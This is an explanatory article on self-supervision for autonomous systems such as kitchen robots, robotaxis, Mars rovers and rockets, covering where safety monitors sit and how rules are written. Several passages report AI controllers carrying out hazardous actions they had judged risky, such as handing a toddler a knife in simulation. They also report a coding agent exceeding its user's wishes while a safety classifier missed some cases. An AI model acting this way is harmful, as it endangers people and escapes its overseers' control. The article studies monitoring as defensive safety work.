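# Run-Time Safety Supervision by the Autonomous System Itself, and How It Preserves Autonomy

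## What self-supervision is and why an autonomous system needs it

Run-time safety supervision means checking a machine for danger, and acting to prevent harm, while the machine is operating. It adds to the testing and hazard analysis that engineers do before the machine goes into use. Self-supervision is run-time supervision in which the machine's own onboard parts do the checking, without waiting for anyone outside. If a remote person, a control centre or separate equipment makes the safety decision, that is an outside check. The subject is part of robotics and safety engineering, and applies to household robots, driverless cars, drones and other machines that work in places their designers could not fully describe.

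### A plastic bowl and a hot stove

*Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects* (Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with a service robot in a kitchen. The robot has to put a plastic bowl beside the sink. Its vision software finds a flat surface that looks ideal, but the surface is the stove, and the cooking plate is hot. The arm starts to lower the bowl, which may give off toxic vapour or catch fire.

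A robot of this kind runs a loop. It senses (camera images become a list of objects and positions), plans (the list and the task become a sequence of movements), acts (the movements become motor commands), and then senses again. The part that pursues the task through this loop is the main controller. In recent robots it is often a learned model, too complex for anyone to verify fully. A plastic bowl on a hot plate is a hazard, meaning a situation that can turn into harm, and its risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Ertle and colleagues multiply the two:

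$$\text{risk} = S \times P$$

Here S is the severity of the accident and P its probability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A worst-case accident that is certain to happen has a risk of 100%. An accident half as severe, with a one-in-ten chance of happening, has a risk of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A year earlier, two members of the same group, Voos and Ertle, had argued in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots* that measuring such probabilities would take an enormous number of experiments, and they preferred graded words from "zero" to "very large". They point out that a person about to touch an unfamiliar stove treats it as at least a medium risk without calculating anything.

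Self-supervision adds a monitor to the loop, which watches the robot and its surroundings for impending danger. In the kitchen, it has to combine the facts that the bowl is plastic and the plate is hot. If the monitor finds danger, the supervisor intervenes. It can block the command to lower the arm, change the command so that the bowl lands on the worktop, or replace it with the output of a fallback controller. This is a simpler controller that takes over to keep the robot safe, perhaps by lifting the bowl away and holding still.

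The monitor has to react before the bowl touches the plate, because an arm cannot stop instantly. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, which contains the states from which the robot, given its braking and steering limits, can still avoid every forbidden state. The safety margin is the distance, time or number of steps that the supervisor keeps between the robot and a forbidden state.

Ertle and colleagues find that the standard engineering terms (failure, error, fault, disturbance, defect, malfunction) poorly describe cases like the one in the kitchen, where nothing has broken. If a robot without a temperature sensor drives too close to a fireplace and burns, it has fully met its specification until then. Because the specification was incomplete, fault detection that compares the robot with it would not detect a problem.

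In 2010 this was a thought experiment. Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that by June 2026 a first batch of 100 household robots had entered home testing, and one robot of that model had heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in a show apartment. Researchers have also begun to measure how often a capable main controller does the equivalent of putting the bowl on the stove. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve general-purpose vision-language models control of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. One instruction was to put a tissue box on a lit burner. Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when simply asked about the risk, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the arm. In about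 half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The researchers also tested models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. These almost never refused, and extra training on harmless demonstrations made them better at the tasks and more harmful.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in Anthropic's Claude models. The models were nearly always safe in written hypotheticals, but when Haiku 5.5 controlled a simulated robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Both teams designed their scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates are a poor guide to how often robots would fail in ordinary home use. Still, a main controller can evidently judge an action dangerous when asked and carry it out anyway, which is a good reason to make the safety check a separate step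 with control over the arm.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers mostly use "autonomous" to mean independent. *Safeguarding autonomous systems* (Müller, Jung and colleagues) defines an autonomous system as one that reaches its objectives "without external intervention" in uncertain conditions. *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) reports similar wording from a planned revision of ISO 8373, the international vocabulary standard for robots, in which a robot performs its task based on its current state and sensor information, without human intervention.

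In a second, more philosophical sense, autonomy is freedom of action, meaning the range of actions and states that remain open to the system. Ertle's survey of the term includes the view that an agent is autonomous when no external barriers block its actions, and the view that it is autonomous with respect to a norm only if it can violate that norm.

A supervisor can leave a system fully independent and still greatly restrict its freedom of action. Suppose the kitchen robot has the rule "keep plastic away from heat sources". It needs no outside approval, so it is as independent as before. But it can no longer put a plastic bowl on the stove even when the stove is cold, and if the rule covers everything within half a metre of the stove, it can't put the bowl on much of the worktop either. Ertle and colleagues accept this restriction. They write that the rule that plastic and heat are dangerous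 together is not true in every case, but that a conservative safety concept can tolerate this, and engineers can add exceptions as they learn of them. An intervention is a false alarm if no harm would have followed without it. A supervisor's permissiveness is the extent to which it leaves the system able to reach the states its task needs. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, describes the extreme case of a monitor that prohibits all movement, which may be safe but makes the robot useless.

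Independence is always independence from someone. A robot with built-in rules does not depend on an operator while it works, but it does depend on the designers who wrote the rules. The engineering definitions of autonomy concern independence from the operator. In the Kantian sense that Ertle mentions, however, laws imposed from outside are the opposite of autonomy, even when they are stored in the robot's memory. One can therefore object, with some justification, that an on-board supervisor preserves less independence than it seems to.

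### The argument for self-supervision

Ertle and colleagues argue for self-supervision in a few lines of their introduction and support the argument in a later section. The argument has the following steps.

1. People want autonomous systems where designers cannot foresee every situation.
2. In such places a safety analysis made before use is incomplete.
3. Someone or something must therefore watch over safety during operation.
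4. If the system is to stay autonomous, it must do this watching itself.

They cite earlier work for the first three steps. The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which they state in a single sentence without a citation.

The idea that autonomy belongs where engineers cannot foresee every situation fits homes fairly well. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models, attributes the danger of household robots less to their tasks than to the setting, with its changing furniture, misplaced objects, pets and children. Ertle and colleagues go too far, however, when they also ask why anyone would need autonomous capabilities in an environment that engineers had analysed completely. Masson's main case study is a robot that measures runway lamps at airports, which are much more orderly than kitchens, and an operator might want autonomy there simply to save labour. The argument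 therefore applies to machines in open surroundings, but not necessarily to everything called autonomous.

Chang and colleagues drew 57 candidate hazard subtypes from housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys, then kept the 17 that a robot arm could cause and their simulator could show. Much about household danger is evidently known in advance, but nobody can list every combination of circumstances, such as a particular bowl, a particular plate and a child who has just come in. Designers can cover the unlisted combinations by assuming the worst everywhere, but Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that the resulting assumptions would be so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. An analysis before use is therefore either incomplete or very pessimistic, and pessimism restricts what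 the system may do. Voos and Ertle still recommend design-time measures, though they regard them as insufficient on their own, and the supervisor needs a source for its first rules.

Monitoring during operation can make up for some of what design-time analysis misses, because a running robot can observe facts about its situation, such as whether the plate is on, whether the bowl has slipped, or whether somebody has stepped into the path of the arm. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, base their case for run-time assurance on the fact that many of the uncertainties engineers cannot resolve during development can be resolved at run time. Monitoring will still miss a kind of danger that nobody wrote down. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that safety holds only as far as the rules are right, and that a rule about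 weapons fails if the robot does not recognise that a hammer can be one. Some robots can be made safe by changing their surroundings instead. Voos and Ertle note that a cage around a fixed robot arm makes it safe by preventing contact, but a robot that hands medicine to a patient cannot work in a cage, so it needs monitoring during operation.

The last step of the argument depends on "autonomous" meaning independent. This independence need not be absolute, and Ertle himself treats autonomy as relative and a matter of degree. If it had to be absolute, one question to the owner would end a robot's autonomy, and the argument would exclude every outside check. People outside the system can be involved to very different extents. They can supply information, as when Schneider and colleagues let a vehicle draw on roadside infrastructure or the cloud while it assesses the risk itself. They can give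 permission in rare cases, as with the "guardian agent" of Fox and Das (2000), which Ertle describes as a safety program that lets harmless actions go ahead at once but requires authorisation for potentially hazardous ones. Or they can approve everything the machine does, and only this constant dependence conflicts with independence.

Cutting the robot's connection is a practical way to tell the cases apart. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires that safety-critical local protection remain available when central monitoring or remote services are not. A robot is supervising itself if, with its connection down, it still keeps the bowl off the hot plate and merely postpones an odd request until the owner answers.

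On-board supervision is also useful where autonomy is not a goal, because a human may be unable to take over in time. Schneider and colleagues discuss cars at automation level 3, where the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Critics doubt that this works, because a driver can take longer to resume control than the car's sensors can look ahead.

### Limits fixed in advance and risk assessed on the move

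A machine that supervises itself still needs something to measure the situation against. *Safety Assurance Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wardziński, 2008) contrasts two strategies. In the first, engineers identify hazardous sequences of events beforehand and build a barrier against each, such as a minimum distance or a ban on plastic above a hot plate. In the second, they design a vehicle that assesses the risk of its possible actions as it operates and selects the safest.

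Barriers classify each state as either allowed or forbidden. According to Ertle, Wardziński objects that this leaves no way to trade one hazard against another when two occur together. In Masson's driving example, one rule makes a car brake when it is too close to the car in front, and another makes it speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic both rules apply. A supervisor that uses only barriers can reach deadlock, where it classes every available action as unsafe and cannot identify the least bad one. A graded scale, from an absolutely safe state to an accident, lets it compare them.

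The graded method requires much more of the machine. It depends on situation awareness, for which Ertle uses Endsley's 1995 definition: perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will change in the near future. For the bowl, that means detecting the plate, recognizing that it is hot, and predicting what heat does to plastic. A mistake in any of these steps produces a wrong risk value, whereas a minimum-distance rule needs one good distance measurement. "Select the safest action" is also a poor instruction when taken literally, because the safest action for a kitchen robot is often to do nothing. Ertle's scheme checks the progress of the mission as well as risk and compliance with regulations.

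The graded method allows more freedom of action, at least when the sensing is good. A fixed barrier must always be wide enough for the worst case. Schneider and colleagues, who develop the dynamic approach further, give better performance as its main goal, since a system that knows its current situation and its own capabilities need not assume the worst. The two strategies can also be combined. Ertle and colleagues compute a graded risk for each situation the robot might enter, then set a barrier on the risk scale in the form of a threshold of tolerable risk.

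### Three places for a supervisor on board

Masson describes a common layered design for robot software. A decisional layer turns goals into plans, an executive layer turns plans into sequences of tasks, and a functional layer carries out the tasks, reads the sensors and commands the actuators (the motors and brakes that move the machine). A supervisor can be placed inside the planner, between the planner and the actuators, or in a separate channel beside all the layers.

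Ertle and colleagues put their safety supervisor inside the planner, where it adds risk information to the predicted situations before the robot settles on a plan. There, a supervisor has access to the goal, the objects and their attributes, and several steps of the plan, so it is the part of the robot most likely to detect that the bowl is plastic. It can also intervene gently, by having the robot plan to use the worktop instead of blocking a command. But the decisional layer does not guarantee a real-time response, so a supervisor there is no help when the bowl slips from the gripper. It also relies on the same model of the world as the planner, so if the vision software has labelled the stove as a worktop, both will treat it as one.

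A supervisor between planner and actuators sees each command and the current state just before the machine moves. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a compact version. At each step the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework* monitor predicts a fixed number of steps ahead and applies the rule

$$\text{command sent} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } c \in A \\ f & \text{if } c \notin A \end{cases}$$

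This monitor allows the planner's command, $c$, if it belongs to the set of admissible commands, $A$. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback command, $f$, which keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. It also rejects commands that would make the rest of the mission infeasible, so it preserves some of the car's freedom of action as well as its safety.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey, reports a test on a Spot robot that supports enforcing rules at this point instead of trusting the planner to follow them. As the number of constraints grew, the robot stayed safe when a separate component enforced rules that experts had checked, but not when the constraints were written into the same planner's prompt. However, a supervisor in this position can judge only what reaches it, and a command to lower the arm by ten centimetres contains no information about plastic. A supervisor that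 can block or replace a command also cannot necessarily find another way to do the job, so the robot may stay safe but be unable to finish.

The separate channel has its own means of observing and intervening, so that errors in the main software do not spread to it. Masson cites a tour-guide robot that operated for five months with several safety mechanisms, including a monitor on separate hardware. Such a monitor can usually detect only a few hazards and respond in simple ways. In the kitchen, it might consist of a heat sensor on the gripper and a switch that stops the motors. It would still work if the planner and the vision software both failed, but it could not recognize a bowl, and stopping the arm above a hot plate would not solve the problem. The separation is also often partial. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system for a nuclear inspection robot, but in the version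 its developers built, the safety system and the main controller ran on the same hardware and shared some software. Researchers disagree about how much the two may share. Designs of this type normally prohibit the monitor from using the outputs of learned components, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) allows it.

Many machines need more than one of these. Voos and Ertle describe a robot that delivers medicine in a yellow box. It might hit the patient, which they call a physical risk, and it must react quickly to avoid this. It might also bring the wrong box, which they call a deliberative risk, and a bumper or speed limit can't prevent that. To address both risks, they build risk assessment into the planning layer and the reactive layer below it. Extra layers add less protection if they can fail together, so the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for testing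 safeguards both singly and in combination.

"Safety bag" is an older name for the separate channel. Ertle traces the concept to a system that Klein described in 1991 for moving rolling stock through the shunting yards of a railway station. One channel proposed routes, and a second checked each proposal against the station's safety regulations, written as if-then-else rules, and approved or vetoed it. The safety bag was therefore built as a separate channel but worked as a checkpoint between planner and actuators. Fox and Das, who proposed the guardian agent partly in reply, objected that the rules did not include their own reasons, so the system could not recognise an inappropriate rule, and that rules written for one application were of no use in another. Whether the safety bag counts as self-supervision depends on where one draws the edge of the system, since it was part of the routing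 system but an outside check on the wagons rolling through the yard.

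## Deciding what to check on board and what to leave to people outside

An onboard supervisor need not make every safety decision. Its builders have to consider each decision separately, because a single hazard can call for several. A driverless car near roadworks has to brake if a worker steps out, determine whether the lane ahead is closed, and turn back if a police officer orders it to. Somebody also has to decide whether cars running that software should drive near roadworks.

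### Four questions about each decision

1. How fast does the danger develop? Designers compare the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment when action still helps with the slowest outside answer they expect. If the answer could come too late, the decision belongs on board.
2. Can the link fail? They assume that it fails at the worst moment. If the system has no safe way to wait for the connection to return, the decision belongs on board.
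3. How many systems must one person watch? The number that matters is the load on a bad day, when many machines need an answer at once. If people could not keep up, the machines have to decide more for themselves or fewer of them should operate.
4. Who has the information or the authority? A person outside may know something that the sensors cannot show. The decision may also belong by right to an owner, a fire officer or a regulator, and then the system has to obey.

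The need for a fast decision can conflict with the need for a human to make it. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, imagine a warship whose AI detects a fire in a machinery space. The AI estimates that the engineers inside can neither put the fire out nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve, so it seals the compartment and releases a gas that displaces the oxygen. This kills the engineers but saves the ship. The speed of the fire favours a decision on board, but most people would reserve this choice for a human with authority over the crew.

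The solution is for that human to decide beforehand which sacrifices, if any, the system may make, and for the system to apply that decision. The Royal Navy already assigns risks to named "duty holders", who could make such decisions. The graver the risk to life, the more senior the officer who must accept it.

Designers also have to decide what the system should do when no human responds. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe PACT, a scale of autonomy common in aerospace. At one level the system acts only if a human approves, and at the next it acts unless a human disapproves. The difference matters most when the connection drops or the human is busy, because a system at the first level then waits, while one at the second goes ahead. Requiring approval suits actions that the system can safely put off, and allowing only a veto suits actions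 that are usually right and harmful to delay.

### How far a car travels while it waits

The cost of a delay in a moving vehicle is easy to calculate. Suppose that a car drives at a constant 15 m/s (54 km/h) until a safety command reaches its brakes. An outside check takes 3.5 s, which covers sending the camera images, a person's noticing and understanding the danger, and returning the command. An on-board check takes 0.2 s. These times are assumptions for the sake of the example, not measurements. The distance travelled before anything happens is speed multiplied by delay:

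$$d_{\text{outside}} = 15 \times 3.5 = 52.5 \text{ m}$$

$$d_{\text{on board}} = 15 \times 0.2 = 3 \text{ m}$$

The braking distance must be added to both figures. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car reaches them in 2 s, 1.5 s before the remote command arrives. A better connection would not help much, because if the remote operator takes 2.5 of the 3.5 s, the car would still travel 37.5 m before the command arrived, even with no link delay.

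Even slow machines can create a hazard within seconds. A robot arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels 35 cm in 3.5 s, far enough to put a bowl on a hot plate.

### Rovers and rockets

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the positions of the planets. A rover moving at 4 cm/s would cover 48 m while a signal made a 20-minute round trip, nearly as far as the car in the example. NASA's rover drivers therefore send instructions for a whole Martian day at once. While the rover drives, its software compares tilt, suspension angles and motor currents with limits, and stops the wheels if a value is out of range.

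On-board checks detect only problems that affect what they measure. In April 2005 the rover Opportunity kept turning its wheels after getting stuck in soft sand, because no check on that drive compared wheel rotation with actual progress. Engineers spent more than five weeks getting it out, then added a check for slipping.

For more serious faults, a rover's fault protection cuts activity to a minimum and waits for instructions from Earth. This works because a rover standing still is usually safe, so engineers, who have the best chance of diagnosing the fault, have time to do it. Spirit, Opportunity's twin, needed their help in January 2004, as Glenn Reeves and Tracy Neilson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describe in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (2005). The software that managed Spirit's flash memory needed more working memory than was available, so the computer reset itself,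 and the same fault returned at each restart. The resets also kept the rover awake at night, draining its batteries. On-board protection could restart the computer but could not work out why the restarts failed. Engineers found the cause and commanded Spirit to start without using the flash memory.

A rocket that veers off course cannot stop and wait. For decades, safety officers on the ground followed each American launch by radar and telemetry, and could send a radio command to destroy the rocket before it threatened people below. In February 2017, SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 that relied on an on-board system. A computer gets the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, compares them with boundaries that people loaded before launch, and fires the destruct charges if the rocket violates those boundaries.

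Three months later, Rocket Lab lost its first Electron rocket under the older arrangement. About four minutes into the flight, ground equipment stopped passing on position data. Safety officers could no longer tell where the rocket was, so they ended the flight. Rocket Lab investigated and concluded that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor's misconfigured equipment had broken the link between the rocket and its supervisors. Rocket Lab switched to on-board termination in December 2019.

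On-board termination can also fail. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first flight in April 2023, the system fired its charges, but the rocket took longer to break up than the company had expected. Even with termination on board, people still decide where the boundaries lie. They do this before launch, when they have time to debate it, and the computer applies their decision at a moment when a person might be too slow or unable to see what is happening.

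### One person and many machines

For a stationary car, the delay formula gives a distance of zero however long the answer takes, so waiting for a remote person at a difficult junction looks safe. It mostly is safe for the car and its passengers, but the formula doesn't account for the people behind the car.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations in its early days out of caution.

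Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission gives the timeline. From noon, the cars handled dark signals without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat at junctions with dark signals. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried the cars off the streets.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Over the whole day, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate because, according to Waymo, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA,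 the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500 in its account of a later city hearing, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side. In the clearest case, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff rang the company's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but concedes that its records cannot cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

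A simple model shows how a service that works well on most days can seize up like this. Let N be the number of cars, λ the requests that each moving car sends per hour, s the hours that a person needs to answer one, and m the number of people answering. The load on them is

$$\rho = \frac{N \lambda s}{m}$$

Remote operators can keep up on average if ρ is below 1, but a queue builds if it is above 1. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the following numbers are invented. Ten operators look after 800 cars and take 30 seconds per answer, so they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour and a ρ of one third. In a power cut each moving car sends six requests an hour, so 4,800 an hour arrive at first and ρ is 4. The queue grows until 600 cars are waiting,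 each for half an hour. It then stops growing because the 200 cars still moving send only 1,200 requests an hour, which the ten operators can answer.

Forty people could barely handle such a load, but an ordinary day needs only four. A single cause makes all the cars need help at the same time, so having a large fleet does not even out the demand. The model understates the problem because it treats the cars as separate. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car on its own.

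Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. People outside supply a fact that a single car would struggle to establish, and the car makes the decision. The cars are more independent than they were under the old confirmations, but somewhat less safe if the remote assistants had often answered no.

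Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, would object to the word "autonomous" itself. He told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that such a service is only "highly automated" because people behind the scenes help the cars when they run into problems. The power cut partly supports his view, since the cars could stay stopped without help but some could not decide to move again.

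Software agents also put too many questions to too few people. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, so approval may be little more than habit. As an alternative, Anthropic built a classifier, itself a language model, that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In the company's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That miss rate makes it a weak safeguard, though it may still do better than a person who has stopped reading the prompts.

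### Mistakes that the machine does not notice

A car requests help when its software has low confidence. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, the car won't request help, and a remote assistant may never learn of the error.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson, who gave the main reason as "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers and equipment.

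*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo had filed a software recall after 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. The company paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but the problem recurred. No single car could have detected this, because the evidence was spread across many cars and several months. Waymo could see the pattern, but had already tried and failed to fix it. A regulator can examine the same record without having to defend the repair.

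In its defence, Waymo says its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Sataua reports. Waymo also says that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Both points may be true, but they don't address the department's concern. The crash figures cover all of the company's driving, most of which did not take place beside road crews on a freeway. Reimer adds that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by software that differs from today's.

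An outside authority of this kind is slow and blunt. Its order came six days after the incursion near Burlingame and could not have protected anyone working there that day. In its account of deployment failures, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that human intervention protects little when deviations come to light too late, or when the people in charge lack the information, time or authority to act. The department had the information and the authority, but only a supervisor in the car could have had time to act.

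The order also covers every freeway in California, including long stretches with no roadworks, and Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The cars can still drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Each car is as independent as before, but the fleet has lost much of its freedom of action. It will regain that freedom only when Waymo shows the department that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

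### Can a system certify itself?

A regulator approves a system as it is at the time. Parts then wear out and surroundings change, so the approval may come to rest on assumptions that no longer hold. Recalling the system after every change would be safe but would keep it out of use for much of its life. Fisher and colleagues propose that the system itself assess whether it "remains within the bounds under which it was certified".

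The decision-making software uses two descriptions, a safety model and a self model. The safety model comes from the original certification and records the assumptions, expectations and precautions on which the approval depended. The self model describes the machine's parts and how each should behave. If the self model specifies 20 readings a second from a sensor and only 10 arrive, the software can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned, then rely on other sensors, change the mission or notify an operator. It decides whether to carry on or stop by comparing the machine's present condition with the safety model.

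Fisher and colleagues define certification as a determination by an independent body, so a machine cannot certify itself. Their proposal is therefore open to the objection that it lets the machine judge itself. They partly meet this objection by limiting the machine's role to detecting that it is leaving the certified bounds, or is about to, and taking remedial action, without renewing its own certificate. For example, an aircraft might land itself because a sensor has failed.

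The harder case is when the machine concludes that a change does not matter and carries on. A robot's errors can have the same effect as leniency towards itself, even though it has no reputation or revenue to protect. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor that delivers wrong readings at the right rate is often harder to detect than a slow one. If a car's cameras fail to show a construction closure, and the car uses the same cameras to check that it is within its bounds, it will wrongly conclude that it is. Independent sensors reduce this risk but do not remove it.

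A sensible division is to let the system restrict its own permissions but require people outside to approve any extension. The system could then stop, slow down or give up part of its task without asking. A change would require a recall unless the certifiers had foreseen it and written it into the safety model. Some work would be lost whenever the system restricted itself unnecessarily.

The safety model also has to stay current. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* treats a manufacturer's safety case, the documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough, as something the manufacturer must refine throughout the life of the driving system. An on-board model based on an old version of the safety case would check the car against outdated assumptions.

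The Royal Navy separately checks that equipment is "safe to operate" and that people "operate safely", much as Britain tests cars and licenses drivers. A highly autonomous ship is both equipment and operator, so Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", with its own specialists to examine the training data and the resulting behaviour. They expect that some systems will never qualify. Their interviewees also favoured autonomy that people can turn up or down. They described developers of ships and cars who left out manual controls and later had to fit them or abandon trials.

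### What the law requires of people outside

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, divides the work much as the four questions do. It covers autonomous mobile machinery such as driverless forklifts, but not ordinary road vehicles. In autonomous mode, the machine must ensure its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends a remote supervisor information and warnings of dangerous situations. Through this function, the supervisor may start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but may not otherwise drive it. The supervisor may give these commands only with a direct or indirect view of the area where the machine works.

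A further clause limits the machine's independence by requiring that it be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. A farm robot that could avoid every person and ditch without a connection would still have to stop work once its supervision lapsed. How much a robot can work in a valley with poor reception will depend largely on how long an interruption may last before the function counts as inactive.

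Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more general. It requires providers of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, so the article does not require human approval of every action. The original text applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

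California's rules for driverless cars address what went wrong in the power cut. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, from California Insider, reports that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. One San Francisco dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline. Officials can also close an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. According to Sierra Daily News, cars already inside must drive out, and a company whose cars don't comply risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

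San Francisco's SFMTA asks the state to go further, with emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. A car can receive a fire officer's order in seconds, but it cannot obey while it is waiting at a dark junction for a remote assistant's permission to move.

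## Writing safety rules that still let the system do its work

Once engineers have assigned a safety decision to the onboard system, they have to write a rule for it. The rule must refer to quantities the machine can measure and call for actions it can carry out. It must also leave the machine able to do its work.

SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, is a method and software tool for finding rules that keep a system safe and still let it do its work. Mathilde Machin, Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues published it in *SMOF* (2018), and Masson extended it a year later. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers usually wrote such rules ad hoc, and existing monitors could make very few interventions, such as cutting the power permanently.

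### From a hazard to a rule

The method starts with a hazard analysis. For the runway-lamp robot, which the French company Sterela was developing, Masson described each mission as a sequence of messages and conditions, then applied guide words such as "no" or "other than" to every item. For example, applying "other than" to the message "load the map" produces the case in which the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route through a forbidden area. Of the 1,623 possible deviations, 226 had a meaningful interpretation, and 97 of those could do harm. Masson drew ten hazards from them. Operating rules for people, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will check, address five of the hazards, mechanical design addresses one, and the monitor handles the other four.

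Each of the four then had to become an invariant, a condition on measurable quantities that must always hold. "Dangerous speed" translates directly into v < v_max. The hazard that the robot might block a runway during an emergency landing took more work. The first idea was for the robot to drive itself away, but then safety would have depended on its navigation, battery, sensors and motors all working. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator cannot see it at night from the end of the runway and relies on the position it transmits, so the invariant became that the robot must not move while the communication link is down. A monitor can check this easily, but it makes the robot less independent, because the robot now stops whenever it loses its link.

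There is no established method for translating a hazard into an invariant, and Masson concedes that the translation depends on the engineer's expertise. Later computer proofs about the invariant do not show that it captures the hazard.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, find that engineers mostly choose what to monitor by judgement, or monitor whatever data they happen to have. Their own method starts instead from the safety case and identifies, for each claim in it, the events during operation that would defeat the claim. For each event, they specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger for a response.

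In their example, a driverless car's safety case claims that the object detector meets its safety requirement. Poor performance on the road would defeat this claim, so they monitor the number of missed detections across the fleet. The safety case also claims that the test vehicle represents the real one, which a later change to the real vehicle would defeat, so they monitor change reports. An assessor can then trace the reason for every monitor, although the list can only be as complete as the safety case and the imagination of the people challenging it. Much of this monitoring has to happen outside the car because the counts come from the whole fleet.

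### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

SMOF reduces each measurement to a few values. For the speed rule, v = 0 means the speed is well below the limit, v = 1 means it is within the safety margin just below the limit, and v = 2 means it is at or above the limit. Only v = 2 violates the invariant, so it is a catastrophic state, which SMOF treats as irreversible. v = 1 is a warning state because a catastrophic state is one step away. The remaining states are safe states. A warning state still belongs to the safe set as long as some intervention can still prevent a catastrophic one, so engineers must make the margin large enough for worst-case braking and reaction time.

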